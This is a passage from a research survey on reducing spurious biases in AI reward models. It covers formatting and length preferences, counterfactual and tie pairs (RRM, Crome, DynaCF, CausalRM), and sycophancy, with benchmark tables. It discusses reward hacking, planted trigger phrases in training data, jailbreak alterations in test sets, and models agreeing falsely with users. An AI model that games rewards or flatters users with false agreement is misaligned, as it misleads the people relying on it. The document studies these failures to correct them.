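| With the added pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% |

About 2% of the data turned a reward model with almost no formatting preference into one with a very strong preference. The training formula predicts this for minimal pairs, since the whole update applies to formatting.

The added pairs are effectively ties with biased labels instead of random ones. A modest number of properly labelled ties might therefore remove a formatting bias, although the researchers did not test this. If annotators must choose between two versions of the same text and usually pick the one with bold type, a few hundred of their choices may be enough to create a strong bias.

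Removing the added pairs lowered four RewardBench scores by 4 to 8 points. The researchers see this as a drawback of filtering the data. But the pairs contained no information about quality, so the scores may instead have fallen because better answers in RewardBench tend to have more formatting, or because scores vary between training runs. Two methods that kept the biased pairs and penalised the link between reward and formatting also brought both preferences to between 50% and 53%.

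*SteerRM* (2026) removes formatting bias without training pairs. It finds the features that respond to formatting with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many separate features. One of them responds to the asterisks that produce bold text. These formatting features are in the early layers and are similar across reward models, so the same set can be used for several models. This may help explain why so few pairs were enough to create a bias, because the reward model already had a formatting signal and training only had to attach a weight to it.

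### Signs of overcorrection on benchmarks

A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on easy comparisons, where the better answer also has the richer style, and on hard ones, where it has the plainer style. An overcorrected model does better on the hard comparisons, as SOLAR did in the original RM-Bench results. A drop in easy accuracy alone therefore does not prove overcorrection. After Wang and colleagues reweighted their training pairs, their model's easy accuracy on RM-Bench was still well above its hard accuracy, so it still favoured the richer style.

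The size of the drop also depends on how precisely researchers set the target. Wang and colleagues first aimed for lower easy accuracy and higher hard accuracy across the whole benchmark, then tried a second version with separate targets for each subject area. The second version raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points and lowered easy accuracy by only 5.6, so the overall score rose by 1.7. *SteerRM* reports similar changes for another reward model, with a gain of 10.3 and a loss of 5.5. However, Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to choose the weights. On RewardBench 2, which they had not used for this, the second version lost 4.3 points and the first only 1.4.

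Many tests of debiasing cannot detect overcorrection because they contain only cases where the plainer response is better. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses three benchmarks for bias. One is the hard comparisons from RM-Bench. Another is a set of 1,000 natural pairs, collected for the paper, in which the response people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much formatting. Using natural text avoids testing on the same kind of edit as in training, but a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100% on these pairs.

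In one of their baselines, they continue training five released reward models on a mixture of ordinary pairs and pairs edited in named attributes, such as length, formatting and confidence. They call the edited pairs "counterfactual", a term that doesn't specify the kind of pair. The table shows average accuracy in %.

| Benchmark | Before | After training on edited pairs | Range of changes across models |
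|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5 | 54.5 | −0.8 to +7.1 |
| Natural pairs with misleading style | 32.8 | 37.0 | −2.5 to +15.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 70.5 | +2.1 to +5.5 |

The gains are small on average, and one model, InternLM2-7B, got worse on two of the three tests. Overcorrection can't be the reason, because a penalty on length or formatting would have raised its scores on those two tests. Before retraining, it was the only model that chose the right response about half the time on the natural pairs, so it had less style bias to remove.

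Liu and colleagues had little reason to tune this baseline, because they built it to compare with their own method, which adjusts only the final layer of the reward model and gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. But they also adapted RRM, a method that makes new pairs from existing responses without targeting any specific feature. RRM gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on average, slightly more than training on pairs edited for named features.

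## Training experiments that do not name the spurious feature

Opposed pairs work only on features that a developer has already identified. A reward model may have learned others, and removing one cue can strengthen another. In the earlier example, ties that varied only length moved weight to bold text. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 ways to game a reward. The models failed severely on some of these, and further analysis suggested that isolated surface cues don't capture the problem well. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) points out that developers typically don't know which feature a policy will exploit. A method like ODIN works only if they specify that feature.

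Three methods are designed to work without a list of spurious features. RRM attaches responses to prompts they weren't written for, Crome edits quality attributes, and DynaCF uses edited responses to set the weight of each ordinary preference pair.

### RRM: the same responses under other prompts

*RRM* uses the fact that a response's relevance depends on the prompt, while surface features such as length, formatting and stock phrases do not. Pairing a response with an unrelated prompt makes it irrelevant but leaves these features unchanged.

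For each prompt, the method takes the chosen and rejected responses, plus the two responses to each of two other prompts picked at random. These six responses form 15 pairs under the original prompt:

- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight contain one response written for this prompt and one written for another. The on-topic response wins, even if annotators had originally rejected it.
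- Six contain only off-topic responses, and these count as ties.

Each response in the dataset wins four mixed pairs and loses four. Winners and losers therefore have exactly the same average length, the same average number of bullet points, and the same average value of every other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, including features nobody has thought of. In the linear theory, these pairs shrink spurious weights in the same way as ties.

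Filtering then upsets this balance. Most of the 14 new pairs per prompt are too easy to teach the model much, so the researchers first train an ordinary reward model and run it on a random half of them. They keep a pair if the model's probability is at least 0.2 away from the label, counting a tie as 0.5. The resulting training set has 2.4 million pairs, up from the original 700,000. The filter favours pairs in which the off-topic response has more of whatever the ordinary model scores highly, so the pairs it keeps resemble opposed pairs. The winners in the final data are shorter on average than the losers. The filter can therefore pick out a spurious feature without anyone naming it, but it may also bring back some of the risk of overcorrection.

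The mixed pairs train the reward model on only one quality attribute, relevance. They also can't balance a feature that depends on the prompt. For example, a response that flatters the user's stated opinion fits only the prompt that states it, so in a mixed pair the flattering response tends to be the on-topic, preferred one.

The researchers tested RRM with a pairwise reward model built on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. A pairwise reward model reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts which response is better, instead of scoring each one separately. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from Chat-Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

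The RRM paper also planted a spurious feature by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. It then added the same phrase at random to a policy's responses and used each reward model to pick the best of N. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, although the method does not refer to the phrase. This is good evidence that re-pairing works for features that look the same under every prompt, which are the ones it balances best.

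Policies also improved. With best-of-64 sampling, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average response shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. With DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model, the win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. It was still 51.7% without the ties, so most of the gain evidently came from the mixed pairs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which compares several defences against reward hacking, also reports that re-pairing is effective.

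### Crome: edit the quality, then change the question

Relevance is a coarse standard, since most responses that a reward model has to compare are on topic. In Crome, Srivastava and colleagues at Google DeepMind add quality pairs that target finer attributes. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, does the editing:

1. It reads a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and lists five attributes that matter for this prompt.
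2. It names five things that would raise or lower each attribute.
3. It rewrites the rejected response to improve one attribute at a time, and the chosen response to worsen one at a time, with instructions to leave everything else alone.
4. A further check removes edits that missed their target.

One prompt asks for a table of two causes of global warming. The five attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To worsen accuracy, the editor replaced the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat with a claim that they "make the sky brighter". The edited copy is preferred when the edit improves the response and rejected when the edit worsens it, so traces of editing don't predict the label.

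The list of attributes for this prompt includes format and conciseness, so some quality pairs directly train the reward model to prefer a tidy table or a shorter answer. Crome doesn't need a developer to name spurious features, but it relies on the editing model to determine whether formatting and length are spurious for each prompt.

Srivastava and colleagues create the tie pairs without further editing. They take two answers to the same question, either an original pair or a response and its edited copy, and attach them to an unrelated question. In one example, two answers about the themes of a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about the difference between two standards for serial cables. Neither answer addresses the cable question, so the pair is labeled a tie.

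The reward model trains on everything together with the loss

loss = Σ −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected) + λ Σ −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

The first sum covers the ordinary pairs and the quality pairs. The second covers the ties, where d is the gap between the two scores, and λ, which sets the weight of the ties, is 1. As with random labels, the tie term is smallest when d is zero. (The published formula has a minus sign before λ, which would reward large gaps. The description of the method requires a plus.)

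The 60,000 ordinary pairs come from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Editing and re-pairing produce about 20 new pairs for each of these, and a filter like RRM's cuts the total to about 3.5 times the original number.

A reward model can satisfy these ties by learning that two useless answers deserve the same score, while still giving a bonus for bullet points whenever an answer is on topic. Srivastava and colleagues nearly describe this outcome when they write that the ties teach the model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query". An ordinary tie pair keeps the question the answers were written for, so the model can't satisfy it this way. Only experiments can show whether a model that learns to ignore bullet points on the wrong question also ignores them on the right one.

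### Crome's results

The table shows accuracy in % for pairwise reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward model | RewardBench average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 |

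Srivastava and colleagues repeated the RewardBench comparison with two smaller base models, and with both pairwise and ordinary scoring models. Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points above RRM's in all six settings, but its Chat-Hard score was 1.0 to 3.3 points below RRM's in three of them. On RewardBench 2, Crome averaged 63.6% and RRM 62.0%. Crome was better on factuality and safety, but did worse than ordinary training on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

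Three of the 23 alterations in reWordBench account for about 60% of Crome's average gain over RRM. These three add a known jailbreak prompt (text meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules), and Crome's gains on them were 28 to 51 points. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations, typically by 5 or 6 points, but did 31 points worse when each correct program was followed by the incorrect one.

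Part of the reWordBench gain also comes from Crome's higher accuracy before any alteration. The pairwise Crome model lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy on the altered items, while RRM lost 21.5% and the ordinary model 21.8%, so Crome is only a little more robust by this measure.

The length bias test is more convincing. Srivastava and colleagues selected the RewardBench items in which the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome got 83.2% of them right, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for ordinary training, and it did equally well on items with a smaller length gap. A length penalty would also have helped on these items, but it would probably have lowered Crome's accuracy elsewhere on RewardBench.

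For best-of-N sampling, Gemma-2-9B wrote N responses to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4 compared the picks.

| N | Crome's pick preferred | RRM's pick preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.5% |
| 16 | 41.1% | 20.4% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% |

At every value of N, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner, so stronger selection neither reduced nor increased its advantage. Its lead in the table grows with N because ties become rarer.

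Selection had a worse effect on harmful prompts. The share of attacks that succeeded on WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, rose with N for every reward model, though least with Crome. Between N = 2 and N = 32, it rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with ordinary training, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed at about 6 to 7% with all three.

Srivastava and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, using each reward model to label the policy's own responses. Ordinary training gave a length-controlled win rate of 52.4% and an average answer length of 3,572 characters, RRM gave 56.2% and 3,774 characters, and Crome gave 59.9% and 3,445 characters. RRM made answers slightly longer here but much shorter in the original RRM experiments, so its effect on length seems to depend on the preference data or on how the policy is trained.

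### What the tie pairs add

Srivastava and colleagues trained one version of Crome on quality pairs without ties and four versions with different ties, to separate the effects of the two kinds of pair. Some ties put the responses under an unrelated question, and two other kinds keep the original question. For paraphrase ties, a language model rewords a response. For aligned ties, it rewrites the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one but keeps the rejected one's style. The table shows each version's lead over RRM in percentage points.

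| Added to the quality pairs | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated-question ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Aligned ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated-question and aligned ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

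Of the versions with ties, only the mixture outperformed quality pairs alone on both RewardBench and reWordBench. Paraphrase ties and aligned ties did marginally worse on RewardBench, and unrelated-question ties did worse on reWordBench. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that every version with ties outperforms quality pairs alone.

The ties clearly improved accuracy on Chat-Hard. Without them, Crome was 7 points below RRM there, close to the level of ordinary training, and unrelated-question ties recovered the whole loss. This fits the theory, in which quality pairs barely change an existing spurious weight while ties act on it directly. Another explanation is possible, because many of the wrong responses in Chat-Hard answer a similar but different instruction. Both RRM and the unrelated-question ties train a model to detect when an answer doesn't belong to its question,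 which would help on such items even if the model's preference for length or formatting stayed the same.

Aligned ties come closest to what the theory describes, because they compare two equally good answers to the right question. They also gave the best result on reWordBench, the more direct test of indifference to surface changes. However, Srivastava and colleagues found that the rewriting didn't always keep the content the same, and when it doesn't, a tie label trains the model to ignore a real difference in quality. That may be why these ties lowered the reasoning score by 2.5 points, since a small change can make a reasoning answer wrong. Paraphrasing carries the same risk, and Srivastava and colleagues argue that it also produces less realistic variation in style.

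The safety gain was between 13.2 and 13.8 points in every version. The ties therefore account for none of it, and for almost none of the gain on reasoning.

### The recovery theorem and its main assumption

In a version of the Crome paper from June 2025, Srivastava and colleagues prove that quality pairs can recover the true reward even when there are many unknown spurious features. The later conference version omits the theorem, which rests on these assumptions:

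- There are k quality attributes and ℓ spurious ones, and each is either present or absent.
- The true reward depends only on quality attributes and on products of two of them, and most of the possible terms have a weight of zero.
- The learned reward may use spurious attributes too, alone or in products.
- Each pair consists of a response and a copy in which exactly one quality attribute has been reversed.
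- Spurious attributes do not descend from quality attributes, which means that changing the quality of a response never changes its spurious features.

Training picks the weights with the smallest total size that reproduce the true difference in reward for every pair. With m pairs, the distance between the learned weights and the true ones is then, with high probability, at most

constant × R × (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m)),

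where R is the total size of the true weights outside a small group of the largest ones. If no weights lie outside that group, recovery is exact. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm, so adding a thousand unknown cues hardly increases the number of pairs needed.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption about descent. If no edit changes the length of a response, the difference in length is zero in every pair, so the data don't lead the model to put weight on length. The linear theory showed that they don't remove an existing weight either. In the theorem, the weight ends up at zero because the fitting rule favors small weights. This doesn't protect a reward model that also trains on ordinary preferences, and the theorem covers neither those preferences nor ties.

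Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that editing an answer's quality can also change some spurious features. In the global warming example, the editor made one answer less complete by emptying the description column of its table, which also made the answer far shorter. It made the other answer more accurate by adding explanation. Training on pairs like these rewards length together with quality, which is why Crome also uses edited responses in its ties.

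The bound is also loose. The proof limits the group of largest weights to fewer than k/80 weights. If k is five, the number of attributes that Crome edits for each prompt, the group is empty, and a reward model with all its weights at zero would satisfy the bound. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why clean edits could work even when the spurious features are unknown, not as a guarantee for Crome.

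### DynaCF: edited responses as probes

If a reward model learns from an edited response as a labelled example, any flaw in that response becomes a flaw in the training data. *DynaCF* (Liu and colleagues, June 2026) reduces this risk by training only on the original pairs. It uses edited responses to measure how much the model's current preference depends on presentation, and gives less weight to pairs where that dependence is high.

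DynaCF makes its edits with fixed rules rather than a language model. The rules remove Markdown, shorten repetitive text, cut filler and replace overconfident or formulaic phrases in the chosen response. The rules for mathematics and code are stricter and must preserve every number. This means DynaCF does name its cues, as four broad types (length, format, verbosity and tone). But unlike someone building opposed pairs, a developer using DynaCF doesn't have to decide whether the model rewards a cue too much or too little.

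Let m be the current score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and m′ the same difference after an edit. The sensitivity of the pair is

s = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits for which m′ is below zero),

where μ sets the penalty for edits that leave the chosen response behind. The pair's ordinary loss then gets the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 1.6 points higher after its Markdown is removed. The pair then gets a weight of 0.6. If the lead falls to 0.5 points instead, the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1.

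Liu and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the model built on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the one built on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on comparisons with matching styles also rose, by 3.8 and 1.4 points respectively, so the models got better at judging content as well as rewarding style less. Both were still far more accurate on easy comparisons (about 91%), which means a strong preference for style remained.

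The timing of the measurement turned out to matter a great deal. These are the results for the 4B model on RM-Bench, in % accuracy:

| When sensitivity is measured | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Once, before training | 88.7 | 72.1 | 38.5 |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 90.0 | 73.2 | 40.2 |
| Throughout training | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |

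Weights fixed before training made the model worse at every level of difficulty. A model that has not yet learned any preferences has no shortcuts to detect, so its sensitivity scores are mostly noise and the weights suppress useful pairs. Measuring sensitivity only once, after the warm-up, also did some harm, while more frequent updates gave steadily better results. Other methods that use a fixed model to choose their data once may have the same problem. The filters in RRM and Crome work this way, although they use a fully trained model.

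Liu and colleagues also tried adding the edited responses to the training data. They paired each edited chosen response with the original rejected one and labelled the edited response as the winner. This lowered the RM-Bench average from 73.1% to between 71.8% and 72.6%, depending on how heavily they weighted the added pairs. These pairs aren't minimal, so the result is not evidence against training on minimal pairs. The minimal pair would be the chosen response and its own edited copy, labelled as a tie, and they did not test that.

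### Extra data or the editing model's knowledge?

Crome adds about 150,000 training pairs and uses a language model that contains a lot of information about what makes an answer good. Either the extra pairs or this information could raise a reward model's accuracy, even if minimal editing had no effect.

The amount of training data does not explain why Crome outperforms RRM. When Srivastava and colleagues gave RRM 50% more data, its RewardBench average stayed at 82.5%. When they cut Crome's training set by a third, Crome still scored 86.0%, and its reWordBench score did not fall.

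The editor's knowledge is harder to rule out as a source of Crome's gains. With a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. It led RRM by 2.6 and 3.2 points respectively, about half its lead with Gemini or less, and trailed RRM by 3.3 points on Chat-Hard. A better editor may simply make cleaner edits, but the safety results suggest that its knowledge matters. Crome's safety accuracy (87.0% in this comparison) is close to Gemini's when Gemini judges the same items directly (86.3%). When Srivastava and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with 20,000 pairs from Skywork, on which ordinary training already reaches 88.7% on safety, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 12.4 points to 1.2 on safety and from 5.3 to 1.8 on the RewardBench average.

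Srivastava and colleagues reply that Crome must be doing more than copying Gemini, its editor, because its RewardBench average is 2.9 points higher than Gemini's. That gap does show that the reward model learned more than Gemini's verdicts. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Gemini, because Crome also trained on 60,000 ordinary preferences, and Gemini judged without a list of attributes or any special prompt.

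Another control kept the editor but replaced the quality attributes with five superficial ones, such as emojis, length and the use of the passive voice. The RewardBench average was 4.6 points lower than with Crome. This confirms that the choice of attributes matters. It is weaker evidence about minimal editing, because training a model to score responses on emojis could itself make the model worse.

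A cleaner control would have Gemini label pairs of independent responses to the same prompts, using the same five attributes, then apply the same filter and add the same ties until the training sets were equal in size. The reward model would still receive Gemini's knowledge and the same amount of data, but not the controlled edits, so any remaining advantage for Crome would come from the edits.

DynaCF needs a different control because it adds no training pairs and uses no editing model. Its sensitivity score also penalises pairs that the model ranks wrongly both before and after the edit, and some of those have wrong labels. Reducing the weight of mislabelled pairs could improve a reward model even if the model had no shortcuts. Reweighting the same pairs by their ordinary loss, without any edited responses, would show how much of the gain comes from reducing the weight of mislabelled pairs.

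## Experiments on sycophancy

Sycophancy is inappropriate agreement with the user, such as endorsing a false claim or praising weak work. It is harder to isolate than length. A program can measure length by counting words, but whether a response is sycophantic also depends on what the user said and what is true. For example, "Yes, that's right" is a good way to start an answer only if the user is right. Adding agreement also usually changes what the answer claims, whereas adding filler changes little besides length.

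### Varying the response or the user's opinion

Suppose a user writes, "I think salt clears icy roads by warming the ice. Is that right?" An accurate reply is "No. Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C." An editor can make this reply more sycophantic in two ways.

| Edit | Edited response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering tone | What a thoughtful question! No. Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C. | Equal, or a random winner |
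| False agreement | Yes. Salt warms the ice, so it melts even a little below 0 °C. | Original is chosen |

These are response-side pairs, because the prompt stays the same. The flattering edit doesn't change the facts, so it makes a tie pair if the developer considers flattery harmless. The other edit makes a quality pair, but it changes both accuracy and agreement with the user. A reward model trained only on pairs of this second kind could learn to prefer any response that contradicts the user.

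A prompt-side pair keeps the responses fixed and changes the user's opinion. The question "Why do people put salt on icy roads?" could end with "I think it lowers the freezing point of water" or with "I think it warms the ice". The accurate explanation is the same in both cases, but scores under different prompts aren't comparable. The test therefore scores an accurate and an inaccurate response under both prompts, and compares how much higher the accurate one scores under each.

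Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, use this kind of comparison for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They measure how far the model's answer leads another option when the user gives no opinion. The "push" is how much that lead shrinks when the user claims the other option is correct. The answer can change to the user's option only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. In a reward model, a push of 1.5 points would reverse the ranking if the accurate response led by 1 point, but not if it led by 2. A model whose ranking changes less often may therefore have larger original leads, even if users' claims influence it just as much.

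Training on both versions of the prompt, one where the user is right and one where the user is wrong, separates agreement from accuracy if the accurate response is always chosen. In the linear theory, suppose the accurate response scores 1 point higher than the other response on accuracy. On agreement, it scores 1 point higher when the user is right and 1 point lower when the user is wrong. With equal numbers of both versions, the mean difference in agreement and its cross-moment with the difference in accuracy are both zero, so agreement gets no weight.

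If users are right 80% of the time, the mean and the cross-moment both rise to 0.6. A model that measures accuracy perfectly would still give agreement no weight, but one that measures it with an error of variance 1 would give accuracy a weight of 0.78 and agreement 0.73. The accurate response would then lead by an average of 1.51 points when the user is right and only 0.05 when the user is wrong.

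The opinion of a user who is usually right is evidence about the answer, so it makes sense for the model to use it. Training the model to ignore that opinion could make it less accurate on questions it can't answer by itself. This is another difference from length, which is much weaker evidence about whether a particular claim is true.

### Do human preferences reward agreement?

The best-known explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer responses that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that responses matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language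 Models*. They trained language models on synthetic examples in which the truth of a claim was independent of the user's view. The balanced prompts above follow the same principle.

Sycophancy became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within four days because the model agreed with users too readily. According to a Stanford student project, *CS 224R Final Report*, OpenAI confirmed that its training procedure had unintentionally made the model sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals.

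More recent measurements suggest that the bias in human preferences is modest and varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses endorsed users' claims and whether those claims were valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

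| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters preferred agreement more often when the user's factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. The pattern was reversed in Chatbot Arena, where the users who wrote the prompts also judged the responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when a dataset favors agreement for good reasons, a model trained on it may learn a broader link between agreement and reward, as in the example with users who are right 80% of the time.

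Some sycophancy is also present before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone (training on example responses), models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

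Yao and colleagues found that two behaviours have different origins. Every base model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Giving up an answer merely because the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every fine-tuned version. Since most reward models start out as language models, they may inherit some deference that balanced preference labels would not remove.

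### How often reward models side with a mistaken user

*One Bias After Another* tests five reward models by changing the prompt. The researchers kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user gave no opinion, then added a correct or incorrect suggestion from the user. This filter excludes cases in which relying on the user would be reasonable. A model that ignored the suggestions would score the suggested answer highest 0% of the time when it was incorrect and 100% of the time when it was correct.

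| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Readers need both columns to interpret the results. AllenAI-Llama-8B looks almost perfect when the user is right, but it also favors most wrong suggestions. DeBERTa, an older model, rejected about 40% of the right suggestions even though it had ranked the same answers correctly without the suggestions. Deference can't explain that, so the extra sentence must have disturbed its scores in some other way.

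The researchers also tried to remove the bias by finding a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to agreement and deleting it. The same technique had reduced length bias with little loss of accuracy. For sycophancy, however, it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm.

Shapira and colleagues varied the responses instead. For each prompt containing a false belief, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. Each response is a separate text, so these are not minimal pairs, and differences in style or detail may account for part of the gap.

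Their theory shows that only mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing response with a correcting one, can directly create such a gap. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap's direction depends on the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing response in these pairs. A few pairs with very clear preferences can therefore outweigh many with weak ones. For example, if agreement has a 60% chance of winning in nine comparisons and a 1% chance in the tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative, and the learned reward favours correction.

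Another prompt-side test keeps a piece of text the same and varies whether the user says they like or dislike it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) applies this test to policies trained with a reward that is a weighted sum of named criteria. The weights were fitted to preferences that Gemma gave using the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so giving an automatic labeller written principles doesn't guarantee that its choices will follow them. A stronger penalty on sycophancy narrowed the gap between the ratings of liked and disliked text but did not close it.

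### Planting an agreeing phrase

Several training experiments avoid the difficulty of judging agreement by adding a fixed phrase to preference data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used prompts in which the user suggests an answer but is unsure about it. It added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and to the rejected response with 20% probability.

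Wang, Zhao and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that the score should stay the same when only the spurious feature changes. Pairs of responses that differ only in the phrase and are labelled as ties would train this directly. They consider edited responses too hard to obtain in general, so they add a penalty to the loss instead. The unconditional version penalises any difference between the distribution of scores for responses with the phrase and for those without it. The conditional version makes the same comparison separately among chosen and rejected responses.

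The conditional version of the penalty has the better target. 80% of the responses with the phrase are chosen ones, compared with 20% of the responses without it, so even a reward model that scored only correctness would give responses with the phrase higher scores on average. This difference would be penalized as bias under the unconditional version.

They then trained policies on the rewards and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which all 50 responses contained the phrase.

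| Reward model | All 50 responses contain the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a single response without the phrase is enough for a prompt to count as a success. A policy that used the phrase in 97% of its responses to every prompt would score only about 22% on this measure. (The paper also describes the test as checking whether *any* of the responses contains the phrase, which would be a much stricter test of the method.)

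A deeper problem with calling this sycophancy is that the user's suggested answer is always correct in the prompt template that Wang, Zhao and colleagues give. "Yes, you are right." is therefore true, and a policy that stops saying it has stopped agreeing where agreement is appropriate. The experiment shows that the penalty weakens a link between a phrase and the reward, but it can't show whether the reward model still favours false agreement.

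*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes a similar test of a method called CausalRM. CausalRM splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the score from only one of them. A second scorer is trained to predict preferences from the other part, while training also changes the representation to make those predictions fail.

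The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in HH-RLHF. In the test data, they added it to each response with 30% probability, whether chosen or rejected, so it no longer indicated which was better. The table compares the resulting accuracy (in %) with that of the same kind of model trained and tested without the phrase.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF, no phrase | HH-RLHF, phrase planted | Other datasets, no phrase | Other datasets, phrase planted |
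|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 | 62.3 | 61.2 |

The ordinary model lost 11.4 points on HH-RLHF, and CausalRM lost 1.7. If the researchers added the phrase to each test response independently, exactly one response contains it in 42% of pairs. A model that always chose the response with the phrase in those pairs, and judged the rest as well as before, would get about 62% right. The ordinary model did worse than that, so learning the shortcut probably also made it worse at judging content.

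The reason CausalRM resists the phrase is not obvious. In the training data, the phrase predicts which response people prefer, and the second scorer only pushes information that predicts preference out of the part that the reward ignores. Other parts of the method, such as a limit on how much information the scored part can hold, may explain the result.

These experiments are weak evidence about real sycophancy. "Sure, here is the response:" endorses no belief, and a reward model can recognise either phrase without reading the prompt or knowing any facts. A developer could also delete both phrases from the data. False agreement takes many forms, and the same sentence can be sycophantic under one prompt and correct under another. A more realistic experiment would insert the phrase that expresses agreement equally often after right and wrong opinions, then test whether the model rewards it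 only when it is true.

Very little published work trains reward models on natural sycophancy pairs. In the main experiment, by Bharadwaj and colleagues, miscalibration on sycophancy rose slightly after retraining on opposed pairs. There seems to be no published test of training a reward model on the balanced design, which includes accurate and inaccurate responses for both right and wrong user opinions.

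### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

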